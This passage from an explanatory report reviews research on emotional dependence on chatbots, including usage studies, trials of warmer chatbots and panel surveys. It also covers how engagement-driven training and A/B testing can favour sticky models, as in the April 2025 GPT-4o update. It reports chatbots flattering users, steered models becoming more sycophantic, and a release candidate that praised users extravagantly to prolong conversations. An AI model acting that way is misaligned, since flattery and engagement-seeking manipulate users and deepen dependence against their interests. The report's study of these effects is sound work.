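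False alarms also inflate the estimate of how common the problem is. Suppose that 0.15% was the uncorrected share of users that the more specific program flagged. About 0.10% of all users would then have been flagged wrongly, and the true share of attached users would be about 0.05%, or some 420,000 people instead of 1.2 million. A program that missed most of the attached users would instead make the estimate too low. OpenAI did not say whether its figure was a raw count of flags or had been corrected for such errors. It did say that it had to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

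### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. It looked for "disempowerment", in which a person comes to believe something false about the world, adopts a value judgement that isn't really their own, or acts against their own values.

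A transcript rarely shows whether any of this happened, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for it. They used Clio, a tool that lets them study conversations in bulk while protecting users' privacy. The process went like this:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, filtered out conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones.
2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the rest from none to severe for each of the three kinds of disempowerment.
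3. It also rated four things that might make disempowerment likelier. These were attachment to the chatbot, reliance on it, treating it as an authority, and the user's own vulnerability.
4. The model described the behaviour in each conversation, and the researchers grouped similar descriptions into clusters.

Severe cases were rare. The most common was a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one in 300. The ratings for reliance and attachment are more relevant to this report. Severe reliance means that the user can't function without the chatbot, as in "I can't get through my day without you", and severe attachment means that the user's identity has become tied to it. Each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 300 conversations.

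The study gives the example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At the rates for Claude, about 76,000 of those conversations would carry a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. The number of people would be lower, because someone in trouble may start several conversations a day. This is one reason these rates aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of users.

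In one cluster, users relied heavily on Claude for their romantic messages. They had it write each message word for word, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before sending it. They appeared to send the messages almost unchanged, then came straight back for the next one, and this continued for 50 to 100 exchanges or more. In another cluster, users called the chatbot "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for basic decisions. Some of them may have enjoyed the arrangement, and the researchers say deferring to someone isn't a problem in itself.

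In 0.048% of conversations, the transcript showed a user who seemed to have taken on a distorted belief, and in 0.018% it showed a user who had acted against their own values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers treat these rates as a lower bound, because many people who regret taking a chatbot's advice never return to say so.

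About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software. Claude's overall rate is low partly because software made up about 40% of all conversations. A chatbot that behaved the same way but was used mostly to discuss relationships would have a much higher rate.

The ratings are reasonably reliable for broad patterns but less so for exact rates. Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A moderate case that the model rated severe would count as agreement, which matters a great deal when severe cases are fewer than one in a thousand. The first filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

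Conversations rated higher for reliance were also rated higher for disempowerment potential. That fits the worry that dependent people are easier to lead astray. But the same model gave both ratings after reading the same transcript, so it could have rated an alarming conversation higher on both.

Among conversations on which users had left feedback, the researchers also found that the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at around that time, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to the new models. Different people may have begun leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more and confide in it more. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation, so complaints would not have revealed the problem.

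### Surveys of emotional use

Surveys of the wider population produce much bigger numbers because they count much more ordinary behavior, such as asking a chatbot for advice on coping. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reported on one such survey in November. Nearly a third of adults who had used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, advice on coping or other help with their mental health. Among AI users in severe psychological distress, almost half had.

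These figures can show how many people might be affected if chatbots handle such conversations badly, but they don't measure harm. Colin would have said yes in March, when his use was healthy, and again in September, when it wasn't. A woman who once asked for a breathing exercise before an exam would give the same answer as Owen. To tell these cases apart, a survey would have to ask what happened next, such as whether people had tried to stop or had begun avoiding their friends.

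People in distress have more reason to look for help, including from chatbots, so the higher figure among them doesn't mean that chatbots caused their distress. The percentages apply only to people who use generative AI, so they would be lower for adults as a whole.

### Who scores higher

Questionnaires are better at comparing people than at counting cases. Even without a cut-off, researchers can see which groups tend to score higher.

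Men scored higher than women in both the Taiwanese study of ChatGPT use and the survey of 1,081 Chinese students by Chen and colleagues. The evidence on age is less consistent. In the Chinese survey, scores rose with age until about 22 and then fell, and third- and fourth-year students had the highest scores. Dagnino and colleagues linked compulsive use to being younger. Both findings could be true, since a 22-year-old is older than most students and younger than most adults. So much of the research uses students that it provides very little evidence about people of sixty.

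Students from middle- and high-income families scored higher than those from poorer ones, perhaps because they had better access to the technology. Rural students reported more negative impact than urban ones, though their overall scores were no higher.

Lonely people also score higher. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between loneliness and dependence, so differences in loneliness could account for about 12% of the differences in scores. Loneliness had almost no relationship with how often the students used a chatbot. It correlated only weakly with the uncontrollability part of the questionnaire (0.13) and much more strongly with the negative impact part (0.46). But the negative impact statements cover trouble in real-life relationships and withdrawal from social life, and a lonely student might agree with those even if a chatbot isn't the cause. A survey taken at one moment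 also can't show whether loneliness causes dependence or results from it.

The pattern for insecure attachment was similar. People with attachment anxiety worry that those close to them don't really love them, and need a lot of reassurance. They would plausibly value a companion that never gets tired of them, and Dagnino and colleagues found that fear of abandonment was among the main correlates of emotional dependence. The correlation in Chen and colleagues' study was 0.39, but their measure combined attachment anxiety with attachment avoidance, which is discomfort with getting close to people, so it's unclear which of the two matters more. Someone who avoids closeness might instead like a chatbot because it makes no demands.

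*Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* reports that, among 677 people, problematic use had a correlation of 0.35 with finding uncertainty hard to bear. This fits the accounts of people who repeatedly ask a chatbot the same worried question.

The results for anxiety and depression are less consistent. Among Chen and colleagues' students, dependence was moderately related to both anxiety (0.49) and depression (0.43). Barrios and colleagues found much weaker links when they surveyed 200 university students in Paraguay. Students who screened positive for anxiety scored slightly higher for dependence, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the students' backgrounds and studies. Depression had no significant link with dependence, though the sample was small and the survey measured depression crudely, with only two questions. The dependence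 questionnaires also differed. Chen and colleagues' includes statements about mood and damage to daily life, which unhappy students are more likely to agree with. The Paraguayan scale focuses more on trusting the chatbot's answers and struggling to manage without it, which students can do without being unhappy, for example before exams.

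## Does chatbot use cause harm, or attract people already struggling?

Lonely, anxious and depressed people tend to score higher on questionnaires about chatbot dependence. Chatbot use could be causing their distress, the distress could be leading them to use chatbots, or both. Colin's bad September fits all three explanations. He types until three in the morning and is exhausted at work, so the chatbot may be keeping him awake. But perhaps he was already lying awake after rows with his manager, and the chatbot was the only company he could find at that hour. Both could be true if he lies awake worrying, types to pass the time, turns up late, has another row and lies awake again.

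A man might use a chatbot late at night and sleep badly. Anyone trying to help him needs to know whether the chatbot use causes the poor sleep, results from it, or both. If the chatbot keeps him up, deleting it would let him sleep. If he uses it because he can't sleep, he would still lie awake without it. If each problem worsens the other, he could start by working on either one.

Something else can also cause both heavy chatbot use and loneliness. A man whose girlfriend has just moved out has empty evenings and a reason to be miserable, so he would probably score high on both even if neither affected the other.

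### Why a single survey can't settle it

*Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI*, a survey of medical students, found that dependence on AI correlated with anxiety (0.34), depression (0.32) and stress (0.28). Each explanation above predicts positive correlations like these. The students answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether the anxiety or the dependence came first.

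A single survey can seem to support opposite conclusions. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had few human connections. But among those who used it for company, the more emotionally dependent users were lonelier. Using a chatbot for company may reduce loneliness, while becoming dependent on it may increase loneliness. Or cheerful, curious people may be more likely to try a chatbot, and the loneliest of those who try it may depend on it most.

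Researchers have two better methods. In a randomised trial, they assign chatbots to people at random. The groups should then start out alike, so a large enough difference at the end probably comes from the chatbot. In a panel study, they ask the same people the same questions months apart to see which problem tends to come first.

### OpenAI's heaviest voice users

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published research in two parts in March 2025. The first part, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), examined how people used ChatGPT of their own accord. A language model checked more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user asking for support or the chatbot using a pet name, so that no person had to read them.

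Phang and colleagues focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk aloud with ChatGPT, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day.

They also showed both groups a short survey and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. The two groups' answers were surprisingly similar. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group considered it a friend. The survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website, although voice mode had at first been available only on phones.

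The conversations differed more, with power users' chats containing more emotional cues of every kind. A few people accounted for a large share of these cues. Among about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, most of the cues almost never appeared in the typical person's chats. They appeared regularly in the top tenth, and in more than half of all conversations for a few people. So most heavy ChatGPT users are more like Ruth, the payroll programmer, than like Owen.

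If heavy use steadily drew people in, their conversations should have become more emotional over time. Phang and colleagues found that for most power users with at least 14 days of use, the proportion of emotional conversations stayed flat or fell, while it rose for a small number. But they began following people only once they were heavy users, so they would have missed any earlier changes. They also couldn't tell whether a rise came from the chatbot or from something like a divorce.

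Their most useful evidence on cause comes from comparing ordinary use with the trial that formed the second part of the research. In a separate set of nearly 400,000 ordinary conversations, most of the emotional cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text. But in the trial, where the researchers decided who got a voice, people with one were no more emotional than people who typed. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Someone who had seen only the ordinary conversations could have wrongly concluded that a humanlike voice makes people open up.

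### A trial of 28 days

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and paid $100 to those who finished. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions: text, a voice with a professional and rather distant manner, or a voice with a warmer and more expressive one. They also randomly assigned what people talked about. A third got a personal question each day, such as what they were most grateful for, a third got an impersonal one, and the rest chose their own subject. That made nine groups of about 109 people each.

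The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The table gives their main results as regression coefficients, which compare people who began with similar scores. The comparisons of versions and topics also adjust for time spent.

| Outcome | More time per day | Neutral voice, compared with text | Engaging voice, compared with text | Personal topics, compared with free choice |
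|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising (0 to 5) | −0.05 | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Problematic use | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

These effects are all small. People's loneliness at the start (coefficient 0.88) predicted their loneliness at the end far better than anything about the chatbot did.

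The first column is the most likely to worry people, because longer use went with worse results on all four measures. But the trial randomised only the version and the topic, and participants chose how long to chat beyond the required five minutes. A participant who lost her job in the second week, for example, would have had more time for ChatGPT and fewer colleagues to talk to. The trial's evidence on the effect of time is therefore no better than a careful survey's.

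Phang and colleagues found that people who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more, with a correlation of −0.09. People who used it more tended to socialise less by the end than they had at the start, with a correlation of −0.22, so differences in use could account for about 5% of the differences in how their social lives changed. Yet the people who socialised least at the start tended to become slightly more sociable, the opposite of what one would expect from the two correlations. This is probably regression to the mean, in which people who give an unusually low answer one month tend to give a more ordinary one the next, whatever they do in between.

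So less sociable people did use ChatGPT more, but the link was too weak to explain much of the other link. This slightly supports the idea that long use crowds out time with other people, but it doesn't rule out the lost job, or anything else that changed during the month, as the cause.

The comparisons between voice and text have a subtler problem, because they adjust for how long people chatted, which the version itself affected. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and people with text 4.4. If the voice kept people talking and the extra talking made them lonelier, comparing users who had chatted for the same length of time would remove that harm from the result. The advantage of voice in the table could be real, but it doesn't show whether giving someone a voice chatbot is good for them.

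People who discussed personal topics became slightly lonelier but less dependent than those with a free choice of topic. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with more emotional dependence. These results don't fit well with the assumption that dependence grows out of intimate conversation. Fang and colleagues suggest that these heavy users may have come to rely on the chatbot for decisions and problem-solving, which would be closer to cognitive over-reliance than to love.

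Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole trial, but every group used a chatbot, so the time of year might explain both changes. Dependence was first measured after a week of use, too late to detect a rise in the first few days. Phang and colleagues add that only 981 of the 2,539 people who joined the study completed it. People who found the chatbot dull or upsetting may have dropped out.

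Above all, very few people in the trial used ChatGPT much. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, less than Colin spends in one night.

### Wanting and liking

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a chatbot's behaviour can make people attached to it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports two trials with 3,534 British adults in total. The researchers aimed to vary only relationship-seeking behaviour, which includes jokes, claimed feelings, stories about the chatbot's own "life" and signs of personal interest in the user.

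Kirk and colleagues adjusted a chatbot's warmth by changing the workings of the model, because a user can undo an instruction to be friendly by telling the chatbot to stop. A language model converts a conversation into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers before it produces each word. The researchers made about 16,000 examples that paired a warm reply with a businesslike one, and used them to train another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the model's own numbers at one of the middle layers made warm replies more likely, while subtracting it made businesslike replies more likely. They could also add half of the vector, which let them control how warm the chatbot was.

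The researchers applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at five settings from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (intensely friendly). In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that each step up felt warmer and that the replies still made sense. The vector also made the model more sycophantic, raising its score on a sycophancy test from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The friendlier versions probably flattered people more, so the trials can't separate the effects of warmth and flattery.

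In the larger trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomly assigned the setting, whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, and whether the person discussed their emotional life or British policy. About nine in ten of those who began were still taking part at the end. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

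Kirk and colleagues looked for a pattern familiar from addiction research, in which people keep wanting something even when they get little pleasure from it. Liking is the pleasure that something gives, and wanting is the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may get very little pleasure from the twentieth cigarette of the day and still crave it. After every conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, which measured liking. The main measure of wanting was separation distress, which participants reported each Friday by rating their agreement with the sentence "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week."

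This table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones over the month, in points on scales from 0 to 100:

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 |
| Likeable | +5.44 |
| Helpful | +0.22 (no clear difference) |
| Separation distress | +6.04 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.34 |
| Reliance on it | +2.71 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 |
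| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |

In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. About half of the change came from people finding the friendlier versions less engaging, and the rest from people finding the colder ones more engaging. Separation distress, however, rose in every group, by about 2 points a week on average, and rose faster with friendlier settings.

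Early excitement also fades in a good friendship while attachment grows, so this pattern alone isn't necessarily a bad sign. But Kirk and colleagues point out that friends usually feel better understood over time. Their participants felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, and the decline was steeper with the friendlier versions.

Attachment increased with warmth only up to a point. The researchers plotted a dose-response curve, with the setting as the dose. Liking, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at about +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because people found the most effusive version false or creepy. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaved as if at a setting of 0.28, which is fairly close to the peak. The comparison with addiction fits badly in this respect, because alcohol has no dose beyond which people lose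 interest in it in the same way.

None of this had a detectable effect on people's mental health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The difference between the friendlier and colder versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health, and chance could easily explain both. People felt slightly better right after talking to a friendly version, but that improvement shrank over the month.

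Kirk and colleagues emphasise that four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit, but their data also show no discernible harm from the friendlier versions. The range of plausible values for emotional health ran from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, which rules out anything but a tiny average effect. Talking about emotional subjects left people's emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than talking about policy did. The people who discussed their feelings ended the month about where the single-session group did, while those who discussed policy ended it in better emotional health. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional conversations were a missed opportunity more than a source of harm, though people weren't randomly assigned between the two trials.

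### What ten minutes a day can show about dependence

The researchers chose which chatbot each person used, so the six points of extra sadness can't be due to sad people picking the friendly versions. The difference is good evidence that a chatbot's manner affects how attached people become, but much weaker evidence about dependence.

Six points out of a hundred is a modest amount, and it comes from agreement with one sentence. A person might agree with that sentence out of the mild regret people feel when a holiday ends. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose both the chatbot and a study that 93% of them said they had enjoyed. The study ended for everyone, so its ending can't explain the gap between the friendly and cold versions, but it could explain much of the rise that all the groups shared.

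The researchers also looked for signs of attachment in people's behaviour. At the end, participants could leave or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. Those who did had reported more separation distress (66 points, compared with 36). But people said goodbye to the friendly and cold versions at similar rates on average, because many also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 4% for the other versions. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session, which might reflect attachment or just politeness after twenty conversations.

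Kirk and colleagues then sorted people by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. In 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. The friendlier versions led to one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people. There was one additional case for every 11 people among those who discussed their emotions with a friendlier version, compared with those who discussed policy with a colder one.

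Those figures are less alarming than they sound because the four patterns covered every participant, including anyone whose sadness rose slightly from a very low level. Someone could fit the "dependency" pattern without ever wanting to open the app at home. The trial didn't test for failed attempts to stop, lost sleep or neglected friends, and its set-up made them unlikely. Owen can't stop talking to his character at midnight, but a participant whose conversation ended after ten minutes couldn't find out whether she would have been able to stop.

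So the trials are best suited to detecting an early step that might lead to dependence. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to let people keep the chatbot and use it without limits, then observe what they do.

### Replika against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play the New York Times word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Unlike the other trials, this one compared using a chatbot with not using one. The 155 people who finished took part on more than six days a week, which the researchers checked with daily screenshots.

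Replika had no clear effect on loneliness, social health or how people thought their relationships were going. Its users reported a stronger desire for company, support or someone to talk to on days 7 and 14, but the difference had gone by day 21. The temporary increase might mean that the chatbot made people keener to see their friends, or that it left them wanting something it couldn't give.

Four weeks later, the researchers followed up with participants, and 65 in each group replied. Of these, 14 had kept using Replika (22%) and 40 had kept playing the word games (62%). Only six said they were still using Replika. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that companion chatbots hook ordinary people who try them. Wordle is a demanding comparison, though, because millions of people play it daily, and a habit can be common without being harmful. The six still using Replika could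 also include someone like Owen.

With about 78 people in each group, the trial could also easily miss a difference in loneliness of a quarter of a standard deviation, though it would probably detect one of half a standard deviation. The researchers compared the 31 Replika users who were lonelier or had poorer mental health with the other 47. They found no sign that the chatbot affected the social lives of the 31 more, but that is too few people to be reassuring about a rare reaction.

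Guingrich and Graziano think the effects differed between people in ways the average doesn't show. Those who most wanted company at the start attributed more of a mind to Replika, and those who did so reported larger, mostly good effects on their relationships with family and friends. But their scores on the separate scale of social health didn't change to match, so they may have overstated the benefits because they had grown fond of the chatbot. Nobody had randomly assigned people to believe Replika had a mind, so this part of the study, like a survey, can't show whether that belief caused the effects.

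### Evidence that chatbots help

Other studies have found clearer benefits. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, a review, combined ten studies that measured loneliness and nine that measured depression in older people before and after they used a conversational agent. People did not get worse on average in any of the studies. The effect sizes for improvements in loneliness ranged from 0.02 to 0.96, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

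These figures compare users with their own earlier selves, so the improvement may have other causes. People often join such a study when they are feeling particularly lonely, and many would have felt better a month later anyway. Visits from a researcher who sets up the device and asks how they are might also help. The results still count against a simple claim that talking to a machine makes people lonelier.

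Guingrich and Graziano describe another experiment, by Chandra and colleagues, which had a better comparison group. For five weeks, 89 people talked to a popular chatbot about emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 used AI and the internet as they normally would. The first group became more attached to their chatbot but not more dependent on it, and came to enjoy spending time with other people more than they had before.

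Kirk and colleagues would also predict something like attachment without dependence for most people after a few weeks. Colin's use in March resembled this.

### Following the same people over time

Panel studies lack the control of a trial, but they follow people in ordinary life. Participants choose which chatbot to use and for how long, so researchers can observe people who overuse one.

The best known is *AI Technology panic*, by Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024). They ran the two surveys, a semester apart, that produced the dependence rates of 17% and 24% among Chinese adolescents. Their method, a cross-lagged panel model, roughly compares pupils who were equally dependent on AI in the first survey but differed in anxiety. If the more anxious pupils tend to be more dependent by the second survey, distress may be driving use. The model also compares pupils who were equally anxious at first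 but differed in dependence, to see whether the more dependent ones tend to become more anxious.

Earlier mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but earlier dependence did not predict later mental health problems. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* adds that wanting to escape and wanting social contact partly explained the effect. For example, a pupil who is miserable at school might use AI to get away from it.

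This is the strongest evidence that chatbots attract people who are already struggling, but it has limits. The journal received the paper in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so the pupils can't have used anything like today's chatbots for long. One semester may be too short for harm to build up, and an average across thousands of pupils could hide a few dozen whom chatbots made worse. Studies of smartphones have more often found effects in both directions. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* cites research that surveyed the same people several times and found that smartphone addiction and depression each predicted the other.

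One study of working adults suggests that dependence on AI causes harm. Wen, Lei and Liu (2025), in *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects*, surveyed 1,108 employees of Chinese companies and schools three times over a year. Those who were more dependent on AI in June 2024 felt less energetic, dedicated and absorbed in their work in June 2025, after allowing for how engaged they were at the start and how much they used AI. The coefficient was −0.36, which is large for research of this kind. Lower confidence accounted for about 40% of the effect. More dependent employees had less confidence in their abilities six months later, and less confident employees were less engaged six months after that.

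This sounds like Hailey, who could no longer face an email without ChatGPT. But Wen and colleagues measured dependence only once, at the start, so they couldn't test the reverse. An employee who is losing interest in the job might well hand more of it to AI. They also measured confidence only once, so the dependent employees may have lacked it before they started relying on AI.

Two newer studies, each of which surveyed students three times, had results that don't fully fit either explanation. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* found that students who felt more supported by a chatbot were slightly more anxious in company at the next survey, and that socially anxious students were lonelier at the one after. But feeling supported was also directly linked to less loneliness later. A typical difference in support, about 13 points on the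 study's scale, predicted a loneliness score about 0.9 points lower. A shy student could plausibly experience both effects, feeling less lonely but slightly more anxious around other people. The researchers warn against interpreting these links as causal.

The other, *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, tested the hypothesis that dependence leads to anxiety by helping students avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings. It found that more dependent students avoided these thoughts and feelings less, which pointed towards slightly less anxiety. The researchers don't conclude that dependence protects anyone. They suspect their questionnaire picked up students who were busy with AI and worried about falling behind, and who were therefore less likely to avoid their work. If so, it put Ruth and Owen in the same group again, and repeating the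 survey would not separate them.

Even in controlled studies, people's responses to a new chatbot are related to their earlier chatbot use. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a plain new chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their opinions of it had begun to converge with their opinions of their own companions. Similarly, in the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who had used companion chatbots before ended up more dependent on ChatGPT. Either those people had learned a way of relating to chatbots, or they were the sort of people who would become attached to any chatbot.

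### What this establishes about cause

The trials show that a chatbot's behaviour can cause attachment. When Kirk and colleagues changed how friendly a chatbot was, people became sadder to leave it and more inclined to look for AI companionship. Nobody has shown in a trial that a chatbot caused compulsive use or functional impairment. There is decent evidence that distress comes before chatbot use, but it rests mainly on one study of adolescents using early technology, along with signs that people who want emotional conversation seek it from chatbots.

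These findings conflict less than people usually argue. Distress may largely determine who turns to a chatbot at midnight, while the chatbot's behaviour affects how hard it is for them to leave. Owen felt low before he opened the app, so it didn't cause his low mood, but it could still be the reason he was knocking on his flatmate's door at twenty past twelve.

The reassuring averages don't rule out serious harm to a small minority of users. Suppose a friendly chatbot made one user in a hundred worse by a full standard deviation, a serious decline, and had no effect on the other ninety-nine. The average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations, too little for even Kirk and colleagues' trial to detect. But among a hundred million users, a million people would be seriously worse off. Likewise, a chatbot might be greatly helping a small number of very lonely people without the benefit showing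 up in any trial.

A more informative experiment would recruit several hundred heavy users who want to cut down, like Colin and Owen, help a random half do so immediately, and ask the rest to wait two months. If the first half slept better and saw more of their friends than those still waiting, the chatbot was causing at least some of the harm. If they lay awake or spent the night on another app, something else was probably the cause. None of the trials here did this. They gave chatbots to people who mostly had no problem with them, and for only a few minutes a day.

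## How can a product built for engagement produce it?

Kirk and colleagues could set their chatbot's warmth directly. Companies set it less directly, by training a model on what users seem to like and then testing which version does best. Engagement optimisation means training or selecting a product by how much or how often people use it. It can favour a chatbot that some users can't stop using, even if nobody at the company wants that.

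### From a rating to a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the model behind ChatGPT. In outline, it works like this:

1. The model writes answers to a prompt.
2. Several reward signals score the answers. Some reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like that sort of answer.
3. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
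4. Staff test the resulting candidate for ability and safety, and some of them chat with it to see how it feels.
5. In an A/B test, a small number of users get the candidate while others keep the existing version. The company compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and patterns of use.
6. Managers decide whether to release it.

Users affect the result through their ratings in step 2 and their behaviour in step 5, but neither records why they liked an answer or came back.

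In an invented example, a company gives each of two versions of a chatbot to 1,000 people and counts how many return the next day.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Return because it helped them | 600 | 590 |
| Return because they can't stop | 0 | 30 |
| Total who return | 600 | 620 |

Version B wins by twenty users, even though it helps ten fewer people and leaves thirty unable to stop. The company can't tell those thirty from its other users. If Owen were one of them, its records would show that he opened the app again after midnight, but not that his flatmate had been holding his phone.

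If 1,000 people try each version, a gap of 20 people could easily be luck, but the same percentage gap with 100,000 people per version would be 2,000 people, far too many to put down to chance. A company with hundreds of millions of users can run a test that size, so it can reliably pick out a version whose small advantage comes entirely from people who can't stop.

The effect can also build up over successive updates. Suppose each of five updates loses ten people who return because the chatbot helps them and adds thirty who return because they can't stop. The company would then have 550 returning users who are helped and 150 who can't stop. Its return rate would have climbed from 60% to 70%, so the product would appear to be improving.

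The example assumes that making a chatbot harder to leave makes it only slightly less useful. If version B had helped 40 fewer people instead of ten, only 590 would have returned and the company would have kept version A. Choosing by return rate therefore gives some protection against a chatbot that is much less useful, but very little against one that is slightly less useful and slightly harder to leave.

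### Training on long conversations and hearts

Some developers have openly optimised for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make companions on the Chai app better at retaining users. They used signals collected automatically from users' conversations to train a second model, which scored the chatbot's draft replies so that the app could reject low-scoring ones. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) compared chat models partly by the average time each visitor spent, while acknowledging that retention "may not perfectly align" with what really matters.

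In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used a subtler training signal, the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot put on about one reply in a thousand. They chose it partly because it predicted who would keep using the chatbot. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher.

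Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would earn a heart, and used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then gave real users one of three versions, with no weight on hearts, a little, or rather more:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% |

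The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, at about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. But the biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, the uses where emotional dependence seems most likely. The replies had also become more cheerful, with more exclamation marks.

Training on hearts also taught the model to say goodbye, because users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the version with the most weight on hearts, which sometimes said it repeatedly to someone who hadn't tried to leave. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which might have made it easier for Colin to stop chatting and go to bed. Training on hearts and training on conversation length can push a chatbot in opposite directions, so the effect of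 learning from users depends on which of their actions the company counts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of this sort of selection in a general-purpose chatbot. The company published two accounts of it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries got a third from current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

OpenAI hadn't always counted visits. When it hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, some employees asked why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT, according to their colleague Nick Turley, who became head of the product. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

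That month, engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them to a handful that did well on tests of intelligence and safety. One candidate, which staff called HH, stood out in the A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

HH still had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought something was wrong with how HH behaved. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

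The accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that some hands-on testers felt the model was slightly off, but that none had explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the channel wasn't part of the formal review. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could stop a release, although its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

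Managers therefore had to weigh good test scores and happy users against some colleagues' unease. They released HH, and the rollout finished on Friday, April 25. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality."

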